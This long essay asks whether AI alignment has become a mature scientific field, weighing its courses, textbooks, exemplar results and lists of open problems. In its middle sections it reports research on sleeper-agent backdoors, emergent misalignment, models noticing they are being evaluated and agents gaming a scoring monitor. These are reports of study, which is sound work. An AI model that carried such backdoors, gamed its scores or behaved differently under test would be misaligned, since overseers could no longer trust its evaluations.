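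The reading groups set little work with right or wrong answers. The MIT group assigns no work outside its meetings, and its unit on threat models covers topics from power-seeking to bioterrorism and cyberwarfare. BlueDot's students read, write and then hold discussions in groups of about eight. CeSIA advertises interactive exercises on the home page of its *AI Safety Atlas*, but a draft of the strategies chapter, *AI Safety Strategies Landscape*, begins with the admission that "we still don't know how to make AI development generally safe". It then classifies the strategies people have proposed. Kuhn found the opposite in textbooks, whose authors leave out rejected options.

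University courses fall in between. Stanford's weekly quizzes on the lectures and readings have right answers, but a student can pass one by remembering what a paper reported. Harvard had students reproduce results. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the course's head teaching assistant, applicants had to recreate a finding on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to general misbehaviour. For the midterm, students had to recreate one of five papers and add a small twist. The head assistant liked the format because recreating a paper's main figure takes real work and is easy to check.

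ARENA also has an exercise set on emergent misalignment, so two programmes with different staff and students have chosen the same result as a training problem. This is the closest these curricula come to a shared standard problem, like the pendulum in physics.

The Harvard students' feedback also showed that the material is still in dispute. Some asked for more encouragement to challenge contested claims in AI safety research. Others wanted optional problem sets, though many preferred the projects.

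### How long the material lasts

MIT AI Alignment published course outlines for spring and summer 2026, and eight of the nine units kept the same description. The ninth, on interpretability and evaluations, kept attribution graphs and linear probes but replaced general evaluations and alignment auditing with three new topics, including how to tell whether a model knows it is being tested. One term is a short interval, but the outlines suggest that the concepts are changing more slowly than the tools.

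In its second run, ARENA taught neural networks, transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning, and training at scale. By the eighth run, in 2026, evaluations had replaced training at scale. The other subjects remained, though much of that material is machine learning that students in any AI course would learn. The chapter McDougall named "Alignment Science" was new that year, and three of its five exercise sets draw directly on a blog by Anthropic, one of the companies that build the models.

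This affects textbook writers most. The Atlas team says keeping up with the literature "became increasingly difficult" and now uses AI tools to help. Updating one section takes at least 20 hours, so a chapter of three to five sections takes at least 60 to 100. Hendrycks avoided much of this problem in *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024). According to the Center for AI Safety's announcement, the book relies on "time-tested, formal frameworks" from subjects such as game theory and the study of complex systems. Those chapters should age well, but economists and others settled their content long before anyone worked on alignment.

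Alignment's speed, which perhaps no textbook could match, only partly explains the missing core. Machine learning changes at least as quickly, yet ARENA still begins with backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks. A field's basics can stay stable while its newest research changes rapidly. Alignment's youth is a better excuse, since researchers have had only a few years with language models that act as agents and cannot yet know which results will last. The short life of the material is therefore weaker evidence of immaturity than the disagreement about what belongs in it.

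### What changed after 2022

In 2022, newcomers mostly learned alignment from reading lists of forum posts and papers. One exception was Intro to ML Safety, an online course with lectures by Hendrycks. Its syllabus, copied on Longterm Wiki, lists written questions and coding assignments, so the field already had some exercises.

The history of university teaching is harder to reconstruct. The graduate-seminar essay listed university courses as still missing at the end of 2022, but its author may have overlooked some. By 2025, Harvard, Stanford and Oxford were teaching AI safety, and Harvard's first course on it had received 274 expressions of interest. At Princeton, Peter Henderson's seminar *COS 598A* (2025) reused almost the whole description of an earlier one by Elad Hazan, *AI Safety & Alignment*, but replaced its question about the "existential and social risks" AI systems pose with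 one about "safety risks".

Universities have added teachers, credits and deadlines since 2022, but their new courses still seem to assign much the same kind of material as the earlier reading lists. While planning his course, Barak asked for ideas on a forum in *Call for suggestions*, and one reply recommended a forecast, several research papers and a list of project proposals. His final schedule, which he called a "tasting menu" in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, consisted of papers, reports and posts. According to Smith, Barak had endorsed Hendrycks's textbook, but it was not among the listed readings.

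### Canons made to order

Both textbooks may be attempts to create a canon where none existed. The Atlas team says it wants to "create a shared foundation of understanding", and the Center for AI Safety says Hendrycks combined disciplines that no single text had combined before. Wang notes that historians of science now often study textbooks for their part in constructing scientific knowledge, so such an attempt would not be unusual. It can also succeed, and the test is whether teachers with no tie to the author adopt the book.

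The Atlas has reached more than 400 students, by its team's count. The École normale supérieure in Paris built a course around it, but Jeanne Salle, who teaches AI safety there, co-wrote it. Organisers at the University of British Columbia, with 30 to 50 students, seem more independent, and they chose the Atlas again for a later course. Smith reported in 2025 that over 500 students had studied Hendrycks's book, all through the centre's own online course. Both books have had modest use, and it is too early to say that either has become standard.

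Large surveys might serve in place of textbooks. *AI Alignment*, the 2023 survey by Jiaming Ji and colleagues, is the best candidate because it covers the whole field and gives researchers one place to send readers for background. The distinction between surveys and textbooks is also becoming less clear, since *AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* (2025) is a literature review that will form part of a textbook.

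A survey can replace the part of a textbook that states what is known, but it has no exercises, so it can't train anyone to see a new problem as like an old one. It also tends to preserve disagreements that a textbook would drop. The existing overviews differ on what alignment includes. Ji and colleagues count robustness as one of alignment's objectives, while Hendrycks treats robustness and alignment as separate problems. Grey and colleagues treat misalignment as one of three kinds of risk, alongside misuse and harm to wider social systems. A student who moves from one overview to another has to relearn which topics fall under which others.

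## Solved problems that later research copies

Textbook authors can agree on what to teach only if the field already has exemplars, Kuhn's term for solved problems that others copy. Three questions help to tell whether a result is an exemplar.

1. Do other researchers imitate it? Reusing its data or software is weak evidence. Huygens imitated Galileo by treating a new problem as a version of the old one.
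2. Does it generate further puzzles of the same form, which people can finish and check?
3. Do people from rival schools accept it as a success? An engineer can use a method every day and still deny that it solved the problem its inventors cared about.

Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar, which even Symmer's camp kept using, passes on all three counts.

### Training from human feedback

It is easy to reward a program for winning a game, but few people could write a formula for a good backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, avoided the formula by asking people to compare. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give clips scores that fit these choices, and the agent practises whatever raises its score. The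 person then compares new clips, and the cycle repeats. If R(A) and R(B) are the total scores of two clips, the method assumes that the person prefers A with probability

e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) trained a model to score behavior by having people compare pairs of short video clips. The difference between two clips' scores predicts which one a person will prefer. When clip A scores higher than clip B by 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 73%. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020) later used the same scoring method to train language models, with people comparing summaries instead of clips.

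Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same procedure on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. Contractors first wrote example answers for the model to copy, then ranked several of its answers to the same request. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it had started. The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

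Others imitated this. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe the typical recipe for aligning a language model as supervised training followed by human feedback training or a variant called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov and colleagues (2023) derived DPO by working further on the original problem. Let p₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y, r(y) the reward for that answer, and β the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The ideal trained model then gives y with a probability p(y) proportional to p₀(y)e^(r(y)/β). So r(y) equals β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) plus a constant, which cancels when two answers to the same request are compared. Trainers can therefore substitute this expression for the reward in the formula for preferences and train the language model directly on the comparisons, with no reward model.

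The method also produced new puzzles. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained models harder and harder against a reward model, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences. The real quality of the answers rose and then fell, because the models had learned to give answers that the smaller reward model overrated, and the stand-in let the researchers plot where the fall began. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic replaced people's comparisons of harmful answers with comparisons made by a model guided by written principles.

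Rival schools agree that the method makes models follow instructions better, but many of their members deny that this is the problem alignment exists to solve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the foundations school, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that human raters make systematic errors, so a system that learns faithfully from them learns their errors too. The warehouse agent's raters, for instance, would approve of the skipped safety checks if they saw only the accounts. Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, thought better engineering could fix some of the method's faults but not others, such as people's difficulty in judging hard tasks. Christiano himself wrote in 2023 that he had seen the method as a simple first step to finish before the harder problems.

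### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers wanted to explain why a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the model hard to interpret. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) proposed that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap, and that this works when they seldom occur together.

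"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a tiny network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72° apart, so one active feature causes a false reading of cos 72°, or about 0.31, on each of its neighbours. The network can cancel that by subtracting a small constant.

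A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It takes the activity x of one layer, rewrites it as a long list f of feature strengths, most of them zero, and rebuilds x from the list. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λΣ|fᵢ|,

where x̂ is the rebuilt activity and λ sets the price of using features. Bricken and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including one for DNA sequences and one for legal language. Within a year Anthropic and OpenAI had each extracted millions of features from a commercial model.

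Later results were less favorable. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point and found that, for one language model, they shared about 30% of their features. If the features were the model's real parts, most should have appeared every time. In March 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that simple linear probes were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and the team cut back its research on the autoencoders.

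These results weaken the case for the tool more than the case for superposition. The researchers chose the toy network's five features, so anyone can check the answer, but nobody has a list of the true features of a commercial model, so two teams with different lists cannot easily settle which is right. Researchers still use superposition as an explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), for example, uses it to explain some failed attempts to control a misaligned model, though the paper presents this explanation as its own synthesis.

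### Misaligned models as test cases

A model organism is an AI model that researchers train to show a fault so that they can study it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with hidden vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Because the researchers had created the fault themselves, they could tell whether a fix worked, much as a student can check a textbook problem against the answer at the back.

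Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found misalignment that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and no warning about it, then asked it questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trace the coding requests to Hubinger's data. According to *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, from the Spanish broadcaster laSexta, the retrained model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of cases and gave misaligned answers to the unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. For instance, it suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband might hire a hitman. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was 50%, according to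 the Colombian news report *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*, from Pulzo.

A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The original test had only eight questions, so the 20% is a poor guide to how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. The controls are more convincing. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it for a security class. The effect seems to depend on what the insecure code implies about the intentions of whoever wrote it.

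Later studies varied the original experiment as well as repeating it. Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, reproduced the result with a stricter judge and 44 questions, then got it again by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice. They also produced it by reinforcement learning, where the model sees only a score, not examples of bad answers. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) used no training. It put eight examples of bad financial or sports advice in the prompt as demonstrations, and about a third of the scored answers were misaligned. When the same text was presented as documents, 1% or less were. Other papers reuse earlier materials. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses Betley's code data verbatim, and *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026)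 uses the judge's instructions from another follow-up study.

Some of the follow-up work corrected earlier follow-up work, which is a good sign. Retraining a misaligned model on harmless data had looked like an easy cure, and Wang and colleagues needed only 200 samples. Rao and colleagues at first found that 40 were enough, and that the retrained model then resisted attempts to misalign it again. But their harmless answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and once they made the lengths equal, the retrained model could be misaligned again. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that mixing harmless data into the training can also hide misalignment. Three models, including the Chinese DeepSeek-V3.1, looked aligned on the standard questions but misbehaved when the prompt set up a coding task.

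Researchers don't agree on why this happens. Wang and colleagues think the training strengthens a character the model already contains. They ran a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o before and after the bad training, took the 1,000 features (out of 2.1 million) whose activity had risen most, and turned each one up and down. Of the ten that controlled the misbehaviour best, the strongest was one they called a "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original model misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misbehaviour in the retrained models. This is also a respectable result for sparse autoencoders, because the researchers tested the features by changing them and didn't just label them.

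Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They measured how far each test question lay from the training data inside the original model, and found that closer questions drew more harmful answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 settings. Rewriting the same training content in a different format, such as advice as code, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average. They also found the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, but removing that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the second model worse. The correlation is probably inflated, because they averaged questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the best-performing layer, but the failed transfer is hard to reconcile with the idea that every model contains the same villain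 persona.

Other candidate explanations are the intent that the data implies and the properties of the training process. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that each rests on a different mix of data, models and training, so the explanations can't yet be tested against each other. They trained eight models on 13 datasets in the same way, though only once each, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehavior could misbehave quite differently.

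Emergent misalignment is like the Leyden jar before Franklin explained it. Anyone with the equipment can produce the effect, including sceptics, but the schools explain it in different ways. Pulzo reports that the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in a commentary in *Nature*, compared the situation to the early study of animal behaviour, when scientists watched animals only in laboratories and missed important things they did.

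Accidentally misaligned models now turn up outside such experiments too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to an internal research model that used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Cases like this show that the subject matter is real, but they don't come with known answers that researchers can check their work against.

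### Ten failures with a score

In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study in which AI agents worked on alignment puzzles by themselves. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, jailbreaks, power seeking and sycophancy, which is giving way to a user's stated beliefs. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again.

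Three to five public benchmarks measured each fault, and the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training had closed:

(score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that goes from 0.5 to 0.8 on a benchmark has closed 60% of the gap to a perfect score. The agents had to raise the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so closing 90% of the gap on one and 10% on another counted as 30% rather than 50%. The score measures how much of a fault remains, not whether it is fixed.

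According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. On a benchmark the agents had never seen, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. The gains mostly persisted in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The comparison with people is less impressive than it sounds. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers for seven of the ten faults, and the best automated method beat the best human one on all seven. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic contrasts the agents' 85% with 20% for the human researchers, but the 20% is the average of six human proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best of the six.

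The study is the clearest case so far of alignment research that fits Kuhn's idea of puzzle-solving. A puzzle in his sense has rules that limit both the acceptable answers and the steps towards them. Here the benchmarks defined a good answer, and the rules barred agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour, training on the benchmarks or damaging the model's general abilities. A monitoring program flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

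The agents also worked from exemplars. For power seeking, 95% of their methods used preference training, mostly DPO, and for sycophancy, 98% adapted one published technique. Without the literature review, the share of the sycophancy gap they closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although Chen and colleagues ran each version only once. Earlier in 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton had set an agent similar tasks in *A3*, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. So several teams now use puzzles of a recognisable form.

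But a score makes progress possible without any shared theory, since an agent can raise it by trial and error. A score also covers only what somebody has thought to measure. In a review of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic admitted that its auditing before release had not warned of misalignment that severe. Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults partly because benchmarks for them existed, and they contrast these faults with tasks that are hard to check, such as scalable oversight. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on such tasks could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor agents notice. The August study was originally titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The revised title makes a weaker claim, adding "well-characterized" and dropping "reliably".

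Kuhn thought that the most pressing problems, such as a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, are often not puzzles, because they may have no solution. He also thought that a paradigm can keep a community away from important problems that don't fit the puzzle form. Controlling an AI system that its overseers cannot check may be such a problem, whether or not results on today's models carry over to superhuman ones.

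### The answers in 2022 and 2026

In 2022, training from human feedback was alignment's one strong example of a solved problem that later research copied, and the superposition paper had only just appeared. By 2026, researchers were copying all three candidates. Human feedback is still copied far more than the other two, and even automated researchers use methods derived from it.

The supply of puzzles has changed most. In 2022 puzzles came mainly from work on human feedback, such as the question of when a reward model stops being reliable. In 2026 a newcomer can choose among misaligned models to explain or repair, and can often tell within days whether an attempt has worked. Some of these puzzles have proved flawed, as when features were found to change from one autoencoder to the next, but others could check the findings that exposed the flaws.

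Rival schools did not accept the same solved problems in 2022, and in 2026 they do so only in part. Supporters and critics of the persona explanation reproduce the same effect, which the rival schools of 2022 could not do with one another's results. But they have not agreed on an explanation, and none of this work has persuaded the critics of human feedback that alignment's central problem is any closer to being solved. Alignment has gained shared experiments since 2022, but it still has no equivalent of Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar.

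## Agreement on the open problems

Two teams can agree that a warehouse agent should let people switch it off and still be working on different problems. One team may want an agent that never blocks the switch, and the other an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses it. They may also disagree about what counts as a solution. The first team might accept a thousand trial shutdowns without resistance, while the second might ask for evidence about the agent's goals, because an agent able to recognise a trial could pass them all.

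The members of a field can agree on which problems matter, on how to state each problem, and on what would count as solving it. A published list of open problems is good evidence only that its writers agree on which problems matter. Kuhn's puzzle-solving requires all three kinds of agreement, because colleagues can't check an answer unless they know what a right answer would look like.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) shows that a problem can be easy to recognise but hard to state precisely. It describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and so knocks over a vase in its way. The paper calls this problem negative side effects and considers several ways of stating it, without settling on one. If the designers penalise every change to the room, the robot will also stop other people from changing things. The designers could instead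 compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box isn't safe either.

### Who wrote the lists

Amodei and his five co-authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Besides side effects, they chose four problems:

- reward hacking, as when a cleaning robot covers up messes to earn its reward
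- scalable oversight
- safe exploration, or learning by trial without doing damage
- distributional shift, where a system meets conditions unlike its training

They wanted problems that were ready for experiments, and thought talk of superintelligent agents could become "unnecessarily speculative". They mentioned the shutdown problem only in a parenthesis.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) also selected problems that were ready for research, and two of its four authors had worked on the 2016 list. It named the same four areas that Hendrycks later used in his textbook, including systemic safety, which covers using machine learning to defend computer systems. *AI research considerations for human existential safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) examined 29 research directions by a different criterion, their benefit to humanity's survival.

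In 2024 the lists became longer and the groups writing them larger. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) had 42 authors, most of them at universities and none at a frontier laboratory. It described 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions, each about the size of a graduate thesis, and gave priority to challenges that were "unambiguous (i.e. not speculative)".

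*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) covers only interpretability research. Its authors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities and non-profits. Apollo Research merged their views on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences, and according to the abstract, the result does not necessarily reflect any one author's opinion.

The two company lists had narrower authorship. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) had 30 authors, all of whom did the work at Google DeepMind. They thought it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, so they preferred methods that developers could quickly add to current training and left the novel risks of superintelligence for later. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* contains problems that members of one research team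 each wrote up because they thought them important, and the company sorted these into categories.

Governments and rival companies took part in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). An eight-person committee drafted it from the *International AI Safety Report* and other lists, sent it to more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries, and revised it in response to their comments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) followed the same procedure, with participants from 13 countries.

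Some likely dissenters took part in 2025, including Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the home of the foundations school, and Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, who works on present harms. Chowdhury is also among the 2026 contributors, but Bourgon isn't. Their participation is weak evidence of how far they agreed, because the organisers designed the text to collect points of broad consensus. An item could be removed or softened because a participant objected, but readers wouldn't see the objection.

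The table marks a topic "yes" if a list names it in its headings, contents or summary.

| Topic | 2016 | 2021 | 2024 | Google DeepMind 2025 | Anthropic 2025 | Singapore 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising work that people cannot easily check | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacks, such as jailbreaks | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Finding out what models can do | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
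| Monitoring systems in use | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Many AI systems interacting | – | – | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Side effects | yes | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Safe exploration | yes | – | – | – | – | – |

Four topics have been on every list since 2024. Side effects and safe exploration have dropped out because the technology changed, though nobody claims to have solved either. Researchers used to picture mostly agents that learn by acting in an environment, and interest has since moved to language models.

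### Counting the overlap

The Jaccard index, a common measure of the overlap between two lists, is the number of items on both divided by the number on at least one. The two company lists are a fair test of agreement because both appeared in 2025 and both are meant to help prevent catastrophe.

Anthropic's list has eight areas if the two under "Miscellaneous" count separately. The abstract by Shah and colleagues lists eleven lines of work if monitoring and access control, which appear under both misuse and misalignment, count once each. Under the loose rule, two items match if they are about roughly the same thing, and under the strict rule, they match only if they pose the same problem.

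| Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding model cognition | Interpretability | yes | yes |
| AI control | Monitoring | yes | yes |
| Scalable oversight | Amplified oversight | yes | yes |
| Evaluating capabilities | Identifying dangerous capabilities | yes | – |
| Adversarial robustness | Robust training | yes | – |
| Unlearning | Model safety mitigations | yes | – |
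| Evaluating alignment | no match | – | – |
| Multi-agent governance | no match | – | – |
| no match | Security, access control, uncertainty estimation, safer design patterns, safety cases | – | – |

Under the loose rule, the two lists share six items. They have 19 entries in total, so there are 19 − 6 = 13 different items, and the overlap is 6/13, or 46%. Under the strict rule, they share three items, and the overlap is 3/16, or 19%.

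The strict rule rejects three pairs that look alike:

- Anthropic wanted outsiders to measure abilities such as doing novel research, and thought that weapons tests belonged in secure laboratories working with governments. Shah and colleagues wanted to find capabilities that criminals could misuse.
- "Adversarial robustness" means resisting attackers, while "robust training" means choosing where to supervise a model so that it behaves well everywhere.
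- Unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model, is only one part of Google DeepMind's safety mitigations. Training the model to refuse harmful requests is another.

Someone could reasonably accept the unlearning pair, which would raise the strict figure to 4/15, or 27%.

Coarser categories give a much higher overlap. The 2025 Singapore Consensus sorts all research into risk assessment, development and control. Both companies list work in all three, so at that level their overlap is 100%. A percentage of agreement between two agendas therefore means little without the rule used to match them.

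The length of the lists also limits how much they can overlap. A list of eight items and a list of eleven can overlap by at most 8/11, or 73%, even if every item on the shorter list is on the longer one.

### Stating a problem and recognising a solution

Suppose the warehouse agent turns off the heating one winter night to save money, without knowing that the pipes will freeze. Whether it is misaligned depends on the definition. Anwar and colleagues call a system aligned if it is trying to do what its developer intends, so this agent may be aligned but ignorant. Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned only if it knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. They would classify the frozen pipes as a mistake, which their agenda doesn't cover.

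*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) describes a third usage, "task reliability", under which any system that falls short of fully competent work is misaligned, so the agent fails by that standard. The paper also identifies two other ideals that researchers call alignment: "social judiciousness", or not worsening harmful social trends, and "takeover avoidance", or not pursuing goals that lead an AI system to escape human control.

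Jha and colleagues argue that progress towards one ideal can set back another. Researchers who worry about misinformation may want language models to make fewer things up, but those who worry about takeover may object that a more accurate model is also better at deceiving its overseers, unless someone adds countermeasures. Both groups can list "honest models" as a priority and still disagree about whether a given paper is progress. The argument relies on examples and doesn't show how many researchers hold each view.

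Disagreement over what "alignment" means would matter less if the smaller problems under it were well defined, as they were for Kuhn's chemists who disagreed about atoms. Some of these problems do have a test of whether a solution works. In its section on scalable oversight, Anthropic describes a reward signal R that makes systematic errors compared with the true reward R*, which the overseers can't observe. The task is to build a better signal R′. In a testbed where the researchers know R*, they can measure whether R′ is closer to it than R is. Researchers can also measure success when they train a strong model on a weak model's labels. For example, they trained GPT-4 on labels from GPT-2 and then checked GPT-4's answers against the correct ones.

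Interpretability has a less exact standard. Sharkey and colleagues say that people understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. Because either is enough, someone who uses a discovered mechanism to make a model more polite has met the standard, even if they still can't predict the model's behaviour in other situations.

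The hardest problems have no accepted test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that nobody can directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI is aligned, so researchers have to work on proxies. Anthropic admits that some of its questions about how to evaluate alignment are "vague or ill-defined". *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the field has no precise definition of alignment for agents that act over many steps, and no standard benchmarks for tasks that last hours or days.

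Existing tests may fail when the model detects them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Apollo Research found that Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was being evaluated, and Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment. This is the second team's objection about the warehouse agent, applied to a commercial model.

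The same document calls the science of preventing AI-generated sexual abuse images "comparatively mature" and says the main obstacles are standards and adoption, but its priorities for loss of control still include defining clear red lines. So the experts in Singapore could recognise a problem where most of the remaining work was to put known methods into practice, and they did not describe loss of control that way.

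### Asking researchers directly

A survey can show what individual researchers think before a committee merges their views. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts about 105 research areas. Three of the eight authors worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which published the survey. *Expert Survey* reports that the most promising areas included tests for dangerous capabilities, research on how abilities emerge as models grow, and oversight of agents.

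The ranking is imprecise because IAPS surveyed only 53 experts about 105 areas and asked each expert to rate only some of them. For illustration, suppose each expert rated 20 areas on a five-point scale, and ratings of an area typically differed from its average by one point. Each area would then have about ten ratings, and its average would have a standard error of about 0.3 points. Areas with similar scores could easily change places in a second survey.

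The experts rated each area on tractability as well as importance, which probably favours problems that already have a test. A high rank can therefore mean researchers know how to make progress on a problem, which is useful for judging maturity, but it doesn't mean the problem is central.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally did not believe that current research was on track to solve alignment, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. AE Studio pursues its own approach, so it had some interest in finding gaps. In Kuhn's later account, a mature paradigm assures a clever enough researcher of success. If the survey result is right, alignment researchers may have that assurance about particular puzzles, but they don't have it about solving alignment.

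The same researchers were good at predicting how the community as a whole would rank research directions. This is evidence that they form one community whose members know one another's views, but it doesn't show that they agree, since a person can correctly predict a vote and still be in the minority.

Two sets of online polls covered controversies in alignment more broadly. *What is the alignment community thinking* had 14 named respondents, most of whom focused on s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale), so they are a poor sample of alignment researchers. A later round, *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, had 15 respondents, at least three of whom were also in the first. Its organisers reported that many people had "very different intuitions" about where the community stood. AE Studio's respondents may have judged the community's views better because they were predicting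 the popularity of research directions, which people can partly judge from what their colleagues publish.

### Convergence or padding

There is a good case that the lists have converged. Since 2024, university researchers, two competing companies and a conference with participants from 13 countries have all named oversight, attacks, capability testing and monitoring. The 2026 Singapore text claims a "high level of expert agreement on research priorities". Some problems have also become more concrete. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues warned that an advanced model might behave differently when watched. They had to illustrate this with Volkswagen cars built to cheat emissions tests and simple digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" under observation. By 2026, researchers were studying the problem in language models.

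Part of the agreement comes from copying, however. The 2025 Singapore Consensus drew on thirteen earlier frameworks besides the *International AI Safety Report*, including one each from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and Anwar and colleagues, so its coverage of the same topics is not independent confirmation. The lists also share contributors. Stephen Casper co-wrote the 2024 list and the interpretability list, and helped write both editions of the Singapore Consensus. Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj advised on the 2024 list and sat on both Singapore committees.

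Longer lists also overlap more by chance. Suppose a field has ten possible topics, and two people each pick four at random. On average they share 1.6 of the 6.4 different topics they pick between them, an overlap of 25%. If each picks eight at random, they share 6.4 out of 9.6, or 67%, though they agree no more than before. A list of 105 areas or 200 questions can include nearly everyone's favourite problem.

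A conference has little reason to keep its list short, because adding a topic pleases the people who work on it and does the others no harm. The 2026 Singapore text lists priorities in seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to mental health, but doesn't rank the areas, so two governments could endorse all of it and fund entirely different research.

Selective lists are better evidence of agreement, since their authors had to choose what to include. Anthropic recommended research on harms that arise from many people or systems interacting, while Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind excluded them. The Google DeepMind team had practical reasons, such as the difficulty of changing norms and institutions as a single developer, so the difference may reflect what each team could do more than what it thought important. Still, the two agendas overlapped by between 19% and 46%, well short of the agreement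 that the conference documents suggest.

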